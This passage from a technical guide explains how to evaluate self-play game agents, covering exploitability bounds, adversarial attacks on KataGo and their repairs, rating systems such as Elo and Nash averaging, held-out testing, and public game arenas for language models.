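A successful attack is also evidence of how exploitable an agent is. Go and full-sized poker are too large for anyone to calculate a true best response, so *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed training an approximate one. Like the KataGo attack, the method uses the victim's policy in its search. In games with hidden information, it also calculates how likely each hidden hand is from the way the victim would have played it.

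If u(b, π) is the average payoff of strategy b against the victim's strategy π, then for any attack that the search finds,

u(attack, π) ≤ max over all b of u(b, π)

The right-hand side is what a best response would earn, so a successful attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The rock-paper-scissors player, for example, chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. The best response is paper, which earns ¼. A poor search might settle on choosing paper and rock equally often, which earns ½ × ¼ + ½ × 0 = 1/8. That result proves only that the player's exploitability is at least 1/8, when it is actually ¼.

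For KataGo, the bound is very informative. If two perfect players take each colour equally often, each wins half the games. An attack that wins 97% of games therefore gains 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. This assumes the developer measures the win rate in new games. If they test many checkpoints of the adversary and report the best score from those tests, luck will inflate the win rate.

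Timbers and colleagues checked their method on games where they could also calculate the exact answer. The figures below are the sum of the attacker's gains from both seats.

| Game and victim | Gain the search found | Exact maximum | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, trained agent | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice, trained agent | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97% |
| Simplified Texas hold'em, random play | 8.71 | 8.80 | 99% |
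| Simplified Texas hold'em, a player that always calls | 1.61 | 2.33 | 69% |

Although the last victim is very simple, the search missed almost a third of the possible gain against it. An older method designed for poker found 99% of that gain, but only 65% of the possible gain against random play. The methods miss different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use more than one when the budget allows.

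Ordinary matches are a poor substitute for searching for weaknesses because they can understate how much an agent could lose. A near-equilibrium opponent won 0.72 per game from the trained Leduc agent, only about 30% of what a best response would have won.

Exact calculation is much better than a trained attack when it is possible. In Leduc poker, it took 30 microseconds, while the trained attack took 150 seconds. The benchmark in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) extends exact calculation to some larger board games in which players hide their moves, where it takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

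In chess and Go, exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones. A strong chess program that loses to a single clever line of play can be just as exploitable as one that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much training it takes to find an attack. In Go, their search beat an AlphaZero-style program by exploiting its handling of end-of-game scoring, much like the passing trick. Finding the attack took significantly longer when the program searched more.

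### Taking actions away

The attackers described so far could only play the game, but a stronger one might control part of it. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied an attacker that removes some of a self-play agent's legal actions before the agent chooses one. Losing an action could represent a broken motor on a robot or a software update that disables a command.

The experiments alternated between training the agent and training the attacker. The agent first played 500 games with certain actions missing. The attacker then adjusted which action to remove in which situation to lower the agent's average reward. This cycle repeated 20 to 25 times.

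Kuhn poker shows what such an attacker looks for. Suppose the agent has checked and now faces a bet. With a King, calling wins 2 chips and folding loses 1, so removing the call costs 3 chips. With a Jack, folding loses 1 and calling loses 2, so removing the fold costs 1. Kujur's attacker learned to remove both of these actions. In general, removing the best action in situation h costs roughly

ρ(h) × δ(h)

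where ρ(h) is how often the situation occurs and δ(h) is the difference in value between the best action and the one the agent is forced to take. When an attacker removes actions in several situations, these costs don't simply add up, because each removal changes how often the others matter.

In the largest game, a version of Leduc poker with 5,531 situations for the agent, the agent lost 0.09 per hand normally, 0.63 when actions were removed at random, and 3.00 when the attacker chose which to remove. In standard Leduc, Kujur compared attacks that affected the same number of situations. The learned attack caused a loss of 2.32 and the random one 1.03, so the choice of situations mattered as well as their number. An attacker that couldn't see the agent's private card still caused a loss of 1.71.

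An agent that had trained normally lost 0.58 per hand when the removals began, and continuing to train with them increased its loss to 2.65 per hand. A likely reason is that its opponent was also learning, and an opponent can exploit a player who has no choice.

In one test outside poker, an agent had to reach a goal on a small grid while avoiding a predator. Removing the "up" action everywhere made no real difference, because the agent took another route. But removing whichever action mattered most at each position lowered its average reward from 0.70 to −0.58.

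These results don't measure exploitability, because removing actions changes the game, and even a perfect player might lose if certain actions were removed. The games were small, with at most five actions to choose from, and the attacker needed control of the environment. But the method could help a developer find which actions an agent needs. Disabling a few actions at random, as an ordinary robustness test might, would greatly overestimate the agent's robustness.

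### Setting a budget for the search

A budget can be set as a share of the victim's own training. The humanoid figure below is a share of time steps, and the others are shares of computation.

| Attack | Share of victim's training | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid blocker | Under 3% | 86% |
| KataGo without search, passing trick | 0.13% | 99.9% |
| KataGo with 4,096 visits, cyclic attack | 4.7% | 65% |
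| The same, after more training | 7.6% | 94% |
| The same, at the end of training | 14% | 95.7% |

A developer using 1% of KataGo's training compute would probably have found the passing trick but could easily have missed the attack that works against deep search. These figures probably underestimate how much compute a search needs, because they come from searches that succeeded. Someone who used 14% and found nothing is less likely to have published the result.

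The budget should also depend on who might attack the agent and what they would gain. If anyone can download the agent, an attacker can train against it for as long as they like, so the developer should assume attackers have at least the access that Wang and colleagues had. If people can only play it online, an attacker gets fewer games, but the human attacks on Go programs show that this limit gives little protection when a similar program is public.

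Dividing the budget among several runs is usually better than spending it all on one. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries from different random starting points against each victim and reported the best. If each run has a one in five chance of finding a weakness, five runs will all miss it about a third of the time, and ten runs about a tenth of the time. Part of the budget should go to human testers, who can try ideas the search is unlikely to reach and learn from what it finds.

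The developer should reserve some of the testing budget to keep searching after the first successful attack. Adversary training tends to settle on whichever attack is easiest to find, and that attack can hide others. Wang and colleagues found the ring weakness only because they blocked the passing trick and searched again.

Before relying on a search that finds no weaknesses, the developer should check that it can find them, which they can do by running it against an early checkpoint or an agent with a known weakness. Timbers and colleagues' search beat an AlphaZero-style chess agent that had trained for 50,000 steps but failed against versions with 100,000 or more, even though the standard chess program Stockfish could beat the agent at any level above 5. The researchers think their attacker had nothing to learn from because it never won a game to begin with.

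A failed search for weaknesses is only weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. If an adversary loses all of 1,000 test games, the developer can be about 95% confident that this adversary wins less than 0.3% of the time. That limit doesn't apply to other adversaries, or to the same one after more training.

Failed or weak attacks are more useful for comparing versions of an agent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a Liar's Poker agent, and a series of adversaries, each trained against one of its checkpoints from one seat at the table. Later checkpoints were harder to exploit, which suggests that self-play was removing weaknesses, or at least those that such adversaries could find. Better training methods don't guarantee that an agent will be harder to exploit. In tests from *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adversaries that trained until they stopped improving succeeded 94%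 of the time against a league-trained agent, about as often as against agents trained without a league.

Such a comparison is fair only if every version faces the same search, with the same access, number of runs and amount of computation. The developer should record these conditions along with the best attack found. Finding no weakness in 2,000 processor-days of search is stronger evidence of robustness than finding none in eight hours on four processor cores.

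## Testing on opponents and situations kept out of training

An adversary trained only to beat an agent shows how badly that agent can do against one opponent. Developers also need to know how the agent will do against other opponents, including players unlike any in its training. Most developers start with a rating, which condenses thousands of games into one number, but the meaning of that number depends on which opponents the agent played.

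### What a rating measures

In the Elo system, the chance that player A beats player B, given their ratings r, is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the change in a player's rating as η(S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the predicted chance of winning, and η is usually 16 or 32. A player rated 1,600 should beat one rated 1,400 about 76% of the time. If η is 32, a win adds 32 × 0.24 ≈ 8 points to the stronger player's rating, and a loss subtracts about 24. These changes cancel out on average if the stronger player does win 76% of the games.

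OpenAI's TrueSkill ratings work in a similar way. Berner and colleagues first had 83 reference agents play one another to establish their ratings, which ranged from 0 for random play to 254 for the version that beat the world champions. During a training run, a separate group of computers repeatedly downloaded the latest agent and played it against these reference agents, whose ratings stayed fixed. The system logged each new agent's rating after 750 games, which took about two hours. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games, and chance would typically shift a rating by only about half a point over 750 games, so the ratings were precise enough to track progress during a training run.

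Most of the reference agents were earlier versions of OpenAI Five. The rest came from smaller experiments and mostly had low ratings. A high rating therefore mostly shows that an agent can beat earlier versions of itself. If none of the reference agents tried the creep pulling that beat the one-against-one bot, the rating couldn't show whether OpenAI Five could defend against it.

The system also tried to avoid reference agents more than 10 points away, because lopsided games add little information about a rating. This saves computation, but it can hide a weakness that a much weaker opponent can exploit. A rating system that matched only similar players would not have paired KataGo with the cyclic adversary, which plays like a novice.

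Newer agents also had an advantage because Dota 2 changed during the project, and two agents can play each other only on the same version of the game. OpenAI updated the old agents' code to run on the latest version, but those agents had never trained on it. Berner and colleagues think this contributed to a bend in the rating curve around the time OpenAI Five gained control of buyback and the game had a major update. The same bias probably inflates the 99.9% win rate that OpenAI published in 2019 for its latest agent against its August 2018 agent. A developer who can still run the old version of the game should also play the two agents on that version. The older agent then has the advantage, so the real difference in skill probably lies between the two results.

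Elo also assumes that rating differences add up. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 in each case, so Elo predicts odds of 16 to 1 for A against C, or a 94% win rate. If A wins only 85% of those games, A is still the strongest of the three, but Elo has overestimated its win rate. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games tend to have a consistent order of strength without meeting this stricter condition. OpenAI's scale ran from 0 to 254 through many such steps, so it is safer for comparing agents with similar ratings than for predicting matches between agents with very different ones.

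### Three Go programs that beat each other in a circle

Sometimes agents have no consistent order of strength. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to results from eight Go programs, seven of them variants of AlphaGo. They also looked at three programs that beat one another in a circle: an AlphaGo variant that used a value network, another that used a policy network, and an older program called Zen.

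| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value AlphaGo against policy AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings favoured the wrong player in two of the three matches, and more games wouldn't have helped. With enough games between every pair, the ratings correctly predict each player's average win rate, but the same averages can come from many different sets of results against individual opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves get the same rating, so Elo gives paper a 50% chance of beating rock, even though paper always wins.

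The last column comes from *multidimensional Elo*, which gives each player two more numbers, a and b, and adds a_A·b_B − b_A·a_B to the log-odds of A beating B. This term changes sign when A and B swap, so it can represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that someone can still manipulate these ratings by adding copies of an agent.

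A developer can check whether agents beat each other in a circle without fitting a rating model. For three agents, the developer multiplies the odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. If Elo ratings describe these odds perfectly, the product is 1. If each agent wins 60% of its games against the next, the odds are 1.5 each time and the product is about 3.4.

### Win-rate tables, Nash averaging and worst cases

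The most informative record is the full table of win rates. Testing one new agent in 100 games against each of 83 reference agents would take 8,300 games, about eleven times as many as OpenAI's regular rating. That is too many for a version that will be out of date in two hours, but reasonable for one the developer might release.

A developer can then look for the lowest win rate in the table, as DeepMind did when it compared AlphaStar's training methods. But the lowest of many measurements is partly due to chance. If an agent's true win rate is 70% against all 83 opponents and it plays each of them 100 times, its lowest measured win rate will typically be about 59%. The developer should play new games in the worst few match-ups before trying to fix anything.

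Averaging the table gives a steadier number, but that number depends on which agents are included. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. No agent is better than the others. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's average, because A now loses to two opponents, and raises B's, because B now beats two. Balduzzi and colleagues work with the logarithm of the odds, which is 4.6 for a 99% win rate.

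| Agent | Average with one C | Average with two copies of C | Nash weight with two copies | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/6 for each copy | 0 |

*Nash averaging* removes the effect of the copy. It uses a game in which two people each choose an agent from the table, or a random mixture of agents, and their choices play each other. The method finds a Nash equilibrium of this game and scores every agent by its average result against the equilibrium mixture. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. The two copies of C share the weight that the single C had, so all the scores stay at zero. This is useful for self-play agents because checkpoints from one training run include many near-copies.

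The same method can weight tasks as well as opponents. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, the human baseline tied for first place. They suggest that programs had looked better than people because the collection contained too many games that suited programs.

However, Nash averaging can produce strange rankings. KataGo beats human novices, who beat the cyclic adversary, which beats KataGo. If only these three were compared, they would all score zero, and KataGo would rank level with a novice. That ranking makes sense if an opponent can always choose the adversary to play, but it doesn't help predict the result of an ordinary game of Go.

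Small changes in win rates can also make the scores jump. In another example by Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B and B beats C about 80% of the time. If A wins 45% of its games against C, all three agents get the same score. If A wins 55% instead, and the other results become only slightly more one-sided, A gets all the weight and B's score drops to −1.6. After 100 games, the standard error of a win rate is about five percentage points, so a difference of this size could easily be luck.

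*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* raises two further objections. The equilibrium may put all its weight on a few tasks, leaving the rest of the data unused, and the developer can't make some tasks count for more. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes an alternative based on voting. For example, agents are ranked by their average score on each Atari game, and a voting rule combines the 57 rankings. A developer of a self-play agent could likewise rank checkpoints by their results against each opponent and combine those rankings. But a ranking doesn't show whether the lowest-placed checkpoint lost 55% of its games against that opponent or all of them.

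When deciding whether to release an agent, I would look at both its average and worst results, because either alone can hide a serious problem.

### OpenAI Five Arena

All these measures describe only the opponents in the table. In April 2019, after OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions, OpenAI let the public play it for just over three days. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one bot and wanted to find out how far the same was true of OpenAI Five.

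Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games, to 29 teams. None of the teams had taken part in training, so they were a much better test than the reference agents of how it handled unfamiliar strategies.

Of the 7,215 wins, 3,140 were games that the human players had abandoned, sometimes right after choosing their heroes. Leaving those out gives

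4,075 / (4,075 + 42) ≈ 99.0%

so the loss rate rises from about 0.6% to 1.0%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. People often gave up because they were losing, so excluding those games makes OpenAI Five look a little too weak. But some left for technical or personal reasons, and counting every such game as a win makes it look a little too strong. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives 4,075 wins alongside the 99.4%, apparently combining the wins from one count with the percentage from the other.

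GamesBeat also reports that one team won ten games. Suppose every team had a 1% chance of winning each game, and this one played 45-minute matches back to back for the whole event, about 100 in all. Its chance of winning at least ten would be less than one in ten million. The team must have been far better than average or had found a method that worked repeatedly. If it was a method, then 99.4% says very little about how OpenAI Five would do against people who had learned it. (GamesBeat's other figures for repeat winners don't quite fit OpenAI's total of 42 losses, so it isn't clear how the remaining wins were divided.)

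Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had worked together to catalogue the agent's weaknesses, and that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-written bots have. Only about 0.9% of teams won even once, which supports his claim about easy exploits. The results are weaker evidence against difficult ones, because the event lasted only 78 hours and players had no access to the network, so nobody could train an adversary against it as researchers later did with KataGo.

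### What a run of wins can prove

If an agent loses each game with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of winning n games in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest loss rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, so after n games without a loss, the developer can be 95% confident that the loss rate is below about 3/n.

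| Games without a loss | Upper bound on the loss rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 458 | 0.65% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The first row matches OpenAI Five's record against professional teams. Between October 2018 and April 2019, it won all 12 of the games that Berner and colleagues list. Only two of those were against the world champions. The agent changed during that period, but even if it hadn't, 12 straight wins would be compatible with a long-run loss rate of one game in five.

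The Arena gave a longer run of games without a loss. GamesBeat reports that people needed 459 games to get their first win. Before that game, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that its loss rate was below 0.65%, and the eventual rate was 0.58% with abandoned games counted as wins for OpenAI. Excluding abandoned games weakens the early bound. If players abandoned 43% of the early games, the average for the whole event, about 260 completed games remained, which gives a bound of about 1.15%. The eventual loss rate for completed games was 1.0%.

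The calculation assumes that future opponents resemble those in the test. An agent that wins all 10,000 games against its own checkpoints has a loss rate below 0.03% against those checkpoints, but the bound doesn't apply to human opponents.

It also assumes that the games are independent. If ten people each play 100 games and lose them all, the 1,000 games may not be independent, because each person may have used the same few strategies every time. An estimate of how many people could beat the agent then rests on only ten observations, which give an upper bound of 26% of similar people. To get this below 5%, the developer needs about 60 different opponents.

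Even a correct bound can quickly become outdated. Suppose one player in 1,000 knows a trick that wins 90% of the time, and nobody else can beat the agent. The overall loss rate is 0.09%. In a test with 1,000 players who play one game each, the agent has a 41% chance of winning every game, in which case the developer would correctly report a loss rate below 0.3%. If the player then publishes the trick in a video, everyone who copies it will also win 90% of the time. Something like this happened to KataGo once people learned the cyclic attack.

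### Building a held-out set

*Held-out evaluation* means testing an agent on opponents or situations that the developer didn't use to train it or to choose between versions. Past checkpoints don't qualify if the agent trained against them. A checkpoint the agent never played against is slightly better, but it still comes from the same training run and probably plays similarly.

A separately trained agent is a better test opponent. The final OpenAI Five had the highest rating in its reference pool, but it lost almost every game to Rerun, an agent OpenAI trained separately, which showed how much it could still improve. But Rerun used the same reward and training method, so the two may have shared blind spots. Programs from different research groups can also share blind spots, as KataGo and Leela Zero did. The set of test opponents should therefore include agents with different rewards and training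 methods, scripted specialists, and people.

DeepMind kept validation opponents outside AlphaStar's training league. Vinyals and colleagues found that the main agents could beat a growing share of these opponents as training went on. This is better evidence of general improvement than a rising rating inside the league, because every main agent trains against the players that determine its rating.

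In games that reward cooperation, the unfamiliar players may be partners. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games that DeepMind released in 2021, includes background players that the agents never meet in training. A developer trains a group of agents on one game, then mixes some of them with the background players and counts only the reward of the agents under test. In some tests these agents are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers, while in others they are the minority and have to fit in with the strangers' shared habits. Testing agents only with copies of themselves can miss problems with strangers, such as the Overcooked agent's failure with an unfamiliar cook.

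The Procgen results suggest that developers should also set aside some maps and starting positions before training starts. In a game with a single map, they can still hold out combinations. For example, OpenAI could have kept a few hundred of OpenAI Five's 6,188 possible teams out of training without leaving out any hero.

It helps to test new opponents and new maps separately as well as together. Suppose an agent gets these win rates against opponents of about the same strength:

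| | Maps from training | New maps |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents from training | 70% | 66% |
| New opponents | 52% | 47% |

Most of the drop comes from the opponents, so more varied opponents would probably help more than extra maps. If the developer had tested only new opponents on new maps, they would have seen the 47% result but not known what to change. The comparison works only if the new opponents are about as strong as the old ones, which the developer can check by having the two groups play each other.

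### How repeated use spoils a test

A held-out set gradually loses its value when developers use it to make decisions, partly because they can mistake luck for improvement. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true win rate of 50% against the test opponents. If each plays 400 games, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will on average score about 54.7%. A developer who picks that checkpoint and reports its score has reported an improvement that doesn't exist. With 100 checkpoints, the best would score about 56%. A company that tests several private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best score inflates its result in the same way.

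New games for the chosen checkpoint would correct this, since its win rate would go back to about 50%, but they wouldn't correct for decisions that fit the agent to those particular opponents. For example, once OpenAI had added Pajkatt's item build to training, games against an early wand could no longer show how the bot would handle a build nobody had thought of. If a developer responds to every loss this way, the test set becomes a second training set, even if the agent never trains against the test opponents.

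A developer can use one group of opponents for routine decisions and keep another for a single test before release. If the agent fails that test and the developer changes it in response, the next version's final test needs new opponents. The old ones are still useful for training or routine tests. Recording how many versions were compared is also useful, because a 55% win rate is much weaker evidence of skill for the best of 100 checkpoints than for the only one tested.

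When many developers compete on the same public test, repeated selection can affect the whole field. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated this for leaderboards that give models Elo ratings by comparing how they answer users' prompts. Each simulated model had a level in each of several skills, and each prompt tested a mixture of them. At every step, the simulation added the new model that would get the highest rating.

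The models became increasingly specialised in whichever skills were most common among the prompts. If one skill has 60% of the testing weight and two others have 20% each, an improvement in the first raises the average result three times as much as the same improvement in either of the others. Developers who care only about the rating will keep working on that first skill. Adding new prompts that best separated the models made the specialisation worse. When Liu and colleagues based the ratings on an equilibrium instead of an average, the models kept a wider range of skills.

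The simulation assumes that skills are independent, but real training may improve several at once. The same pressure would still apply to a self-play team that selects for average win rate against a pool in which most opponents play alike.

### Public game arenas for language models

Public arenas partly keep opponents from going stale, because new opponents keep arriving. In 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, launched Game Arena, where language models play one another, starting with chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced plans to keep adding models, games and *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a game.

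The harness can greatly affect the ranking. Chessdom quotes the organisers as saying that models in the first chess ranking received only text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. A model with good plans could therefore do badly because it lost track of the board. The organisers played more than 40 games for each pair of models. At 40 games, the standard error of a win rate is up to eight percentage points, so a 60% result is weak evidence that one model is better than the other. Each model's average over all its opponents is more precise.

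*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes the addition of poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden werewolves through conversation. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. Chess used Elo ratings, while Werewolf used an "Equilibrium Rating", which Kelly doesn't define. Newer models have come out since, so those standings are out of date.

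An arena isn't automatically a held-out test, because chess and poker are public games and a company can train a model on them or against other companies' released models. The ranking also depends on which models take part. If they all have the same weakness, they may never exploit it in each other, and the ratings will look normal.

Running enough matches is another difficulty, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) presents a system that continuously ranks language models across ten games. It fits a Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same kind of formula as Elo, and runs fewer matches between pairs whose order is already clear. As deployed, this saved 61.7% of matches. The system overstated the savings in two team games by counting each match four times, but the other eight games saved almost the same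 share, 61.9%.

Lanctot's system also gives each game equal influence on the overall ranking, so a quick game with thousands of results can't outweigh a slow one. It scores the games on the skills they require, which lets the organisers see which skills their collection doesn't test.

Saving games this way is risky if the system treats a pair as settled because of their results against other models, since such indirect evidence fails to predict circular results. KataGo and its adversary would have looked like a settled pair based on their results against people. Reserving a small share of games for pairs whose ratings suggest a one-sided match could reveal such surprises.

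## Removing a strategy or weakness once it is found

A developer who finds a weakness can often stop that particular attack easily, but it is much harder to tell whether a slightly different attack would beat the repaired agent. The best-documented example is KataGo, whose developers have been working on its ring weakness since December 2022. Researchers have published new attacks on several of the repaired versions.

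### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | The weakness is recent and the older version doesn't have it | The agent loses everything it has learned since |
| Forbid the action | One recognisable action causes the trouble | The agent can't use the action when it would be right |
| Correct the simulator or reward | The agent is exploiting a bug or collecting reward for the wrong thing | The agent needs more training to unlearn the habit |
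| Add the missing situations | People can describe the situations, but self-play rarely reaches them | It covers only what someone thought to add |
| Train against the attacker | A program can carry out the attack, but nobody can list the situations | It takes more games and may protect only against that attacker |

Returning to an earlier checkpoint needs no training, so it is useful in an emergency, such as the last hours before OpenAI's match with Arteezy. But it can be hard to tell whether the earlier version really lacks the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo that got it to give away stones. The weakness looked new because the adversary did well only against fairly recent KataGo networks, but KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the same kinds of positions. The adversary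 had probably specialised in the network it trained against. Before going back to a checkpoint, a developer should therefore test it on the positions where the newer agent went wrong, as well as playing the adversary against it.

Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early by adding a hand-written rule that forbids it. The same kind of fix isn't available for the ring attack, because there is no single action to forbid.

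A ban can also help an opponent. One of Tseng and colleagues' later adversaries started its games by passing several times. When it played Black, KataGo could have passed too and won immediately, because White gets extra points for moving second. A setting that makes KataGo cautious about passing prevented this. With the setting turned off, the adversary's attack stopped working when it played Black, but the researchers think that training with the setting off would have produced another ring attack.

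Tseng and colleagues had to correct a reward while training the adversary that won by getting KataGo to give away stones. They had barred KataGo from passing early, which made some games very long, so they cut the limit on game length from 1,600 moves to 900. The adversary then learned to drag games out to the limit. The training program scored the board as it stood at that point, which could reward the adversary for positions it would have lost by playing on.

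At one point, 59% of games ended this way. When the researchers counted these games as losses, worth −1, the share fell to 22%. It reached zero only after they lowered the value to −1.6. A crushing defeat could give the adversary a reward of −1.35, so at −1 it probably still did better by stalling when it was losing badly. The ban on passing had led to a shorter move limit, which created this reward exploit.

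Adding missing situations to training is useful when people understand a weakness but self-play rarely reaches the situations that expose it, as with the early magic wand in Dota 2. KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from unusual positions for this reason. Some come from the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening sequence that early versions of KataGo misplayed. A Go program that Tseng and colleagues trained without these positions lost to the professional Ryan Li after he played the Flying Dagger. He agreed to avoid the sequence in a second game, which the program won. Two games are weak evidence, but KataGo's developers corrected the same weakness by adding positions from the sequence.

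### Starting games from attack positions

KataGo's developers used the same method against the ring attack. They wrote out positions in which the attack was already under way and started a small share of self-play games from them. KataGo then played both the attacker and the defender and learned from the results which groups survived.

At first, about 0.08% of games started from positions in the attack. Go players online found other versions of it, and the developers added positions from those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

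This worked well against the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that a network from May 2023, playing without search, beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games. By December 2023, according to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo never lost to it.

The researchers then *fine-tuned* the adversary, continuing its training against the repaired network. Its win rate rose from 0% back up to 92%. KataGo was presumably searching only moderately in those games, since the adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The table shows the main attacks on networks in KataGo's official training run.

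| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack after more fine-tuning | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack after more fine-tuning | 65,536 | 27% |
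| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

The 17.5% figure comes from only 40 games, so its standard error is about six percentage points. We also can't read the table as a trend in KataGo's robustness, because the researchers trained each adversary differently and for a different length of time.

#### The gift attack

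The *gift attack* doesn't use a ring. Tseng and colleagues started this adversary from an early checkpoint that hadn't yet learned the ring attack, to make it more likely to find a different one. Training the adversary took a total of 6% of the computation used for the KataGo network it attacked.

In these games, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but here that would recreate an earlier whole-board position, which the *superko* rule forbids. The adversary uses the extra move to save a group of stones that should have been dead.

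*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 98%. At move 344, KataGo gave away two stones and revived one of the adversary's groups, but still seemed to be ahead. It made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366, which decided the game.

KataGo's developer gives a likely explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research. Which superko rule is used makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the shape the adversary builds also occurs in ordinary games, where it is usually harmless. When he changed the superko rule in the gift positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, even though the rule decided who would win. The network had probably learned that the shape was safe without learning the exception.

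The mistake shows up within two or three moves, so search catches it more easily than it catches a ring that closes much later. The adversary's win rate dropped sharply once KataGo used more than 1,024 visits. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had learned the original attack, also beat KataGo with a gift attack when KataGo used a single visit, but he failed at 256 and 512 visits.

#### Another repair and another ring

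In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both the gift attack and the latest ring attack. By May, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. By the 3/n rule, the gift adversary's true win rate was probably below 1.5%.

Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an older ring adversary against the May 2024 network. It learned to get KataGo to form a larger, longer ring, and it won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. The adversary had already trained for more than 3,300 processor-days, and the fine-tuning added 293. KataGo's own training took about 41,500. The adversary's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped, so further training might have raised it above 56%.

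The new attack was also easier for a person to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with the previous ring attack, at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he beat the same network on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. He may have learned from the earlier games, but the result suggests that an attack can still work after repairs, in a form that people find simpler.

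### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If one repair covers only one version of an attack, a developer could try repairing the network repeatedly until the adversary finds no new versions. Tseng and colleagues tested this with *iterated adversarial training*. They took the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had originally beaten, and trained it against the original ring adversary. They then did nine rounds of training the adversary to beat the repaired network and repairing the network again.

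In each round of defence, 18% of the network's games were against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. The network trains on both sides' moves in self-play but only on its own moves against an adversary, so games against the adversary provided about

18 / (18 + 2 × 82) ≈ 10%

of the training data. In trial runs, 20% or more often made the network noticeably weaker at ordinary Go, while 5% or less taught it to beat the adversary more slowly.

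#### Reading the grid

To see whether the rounds added up to a general defence, the researchers played every adversary against every version of the network. If we number the original adversary 0, then network 1 trained against adversary 0, adversary 1 trained against network 1, and so on. This is the usual winner in the first three rounds when the network uses 16 visits:

| | Adversary 0 | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 |
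|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | Network | Adversary | Adversary | Adversary |
| Network 2 | Network | Network | Adversary | Adversary |
| Network 3 | Network | Network | Network | Adversary |

Each network usually beats all the earlier adversaries, probably because the training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. But it usually loses to the next adversary, which can generally beat the older networks as well.

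In nine successive rounds at 256 visits, each network quickly learned to beat the previous adversary in over 95% of games. A developer who tested only against known attacks would see only these wins, so every round would look like a success.

Adversaries 5, 6 and 8 are exceptions in the grid because they did poorly against the networks they trained to beat. This doesn't show that those networks were safer, because adversary 9 later beat all of them. The researchers think these three adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

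Adversary 9 won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries used rings, which varied in size, position and the stones inside them. Pelrine and his colleagues say that a person who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, but the network didn't generalise in this way.

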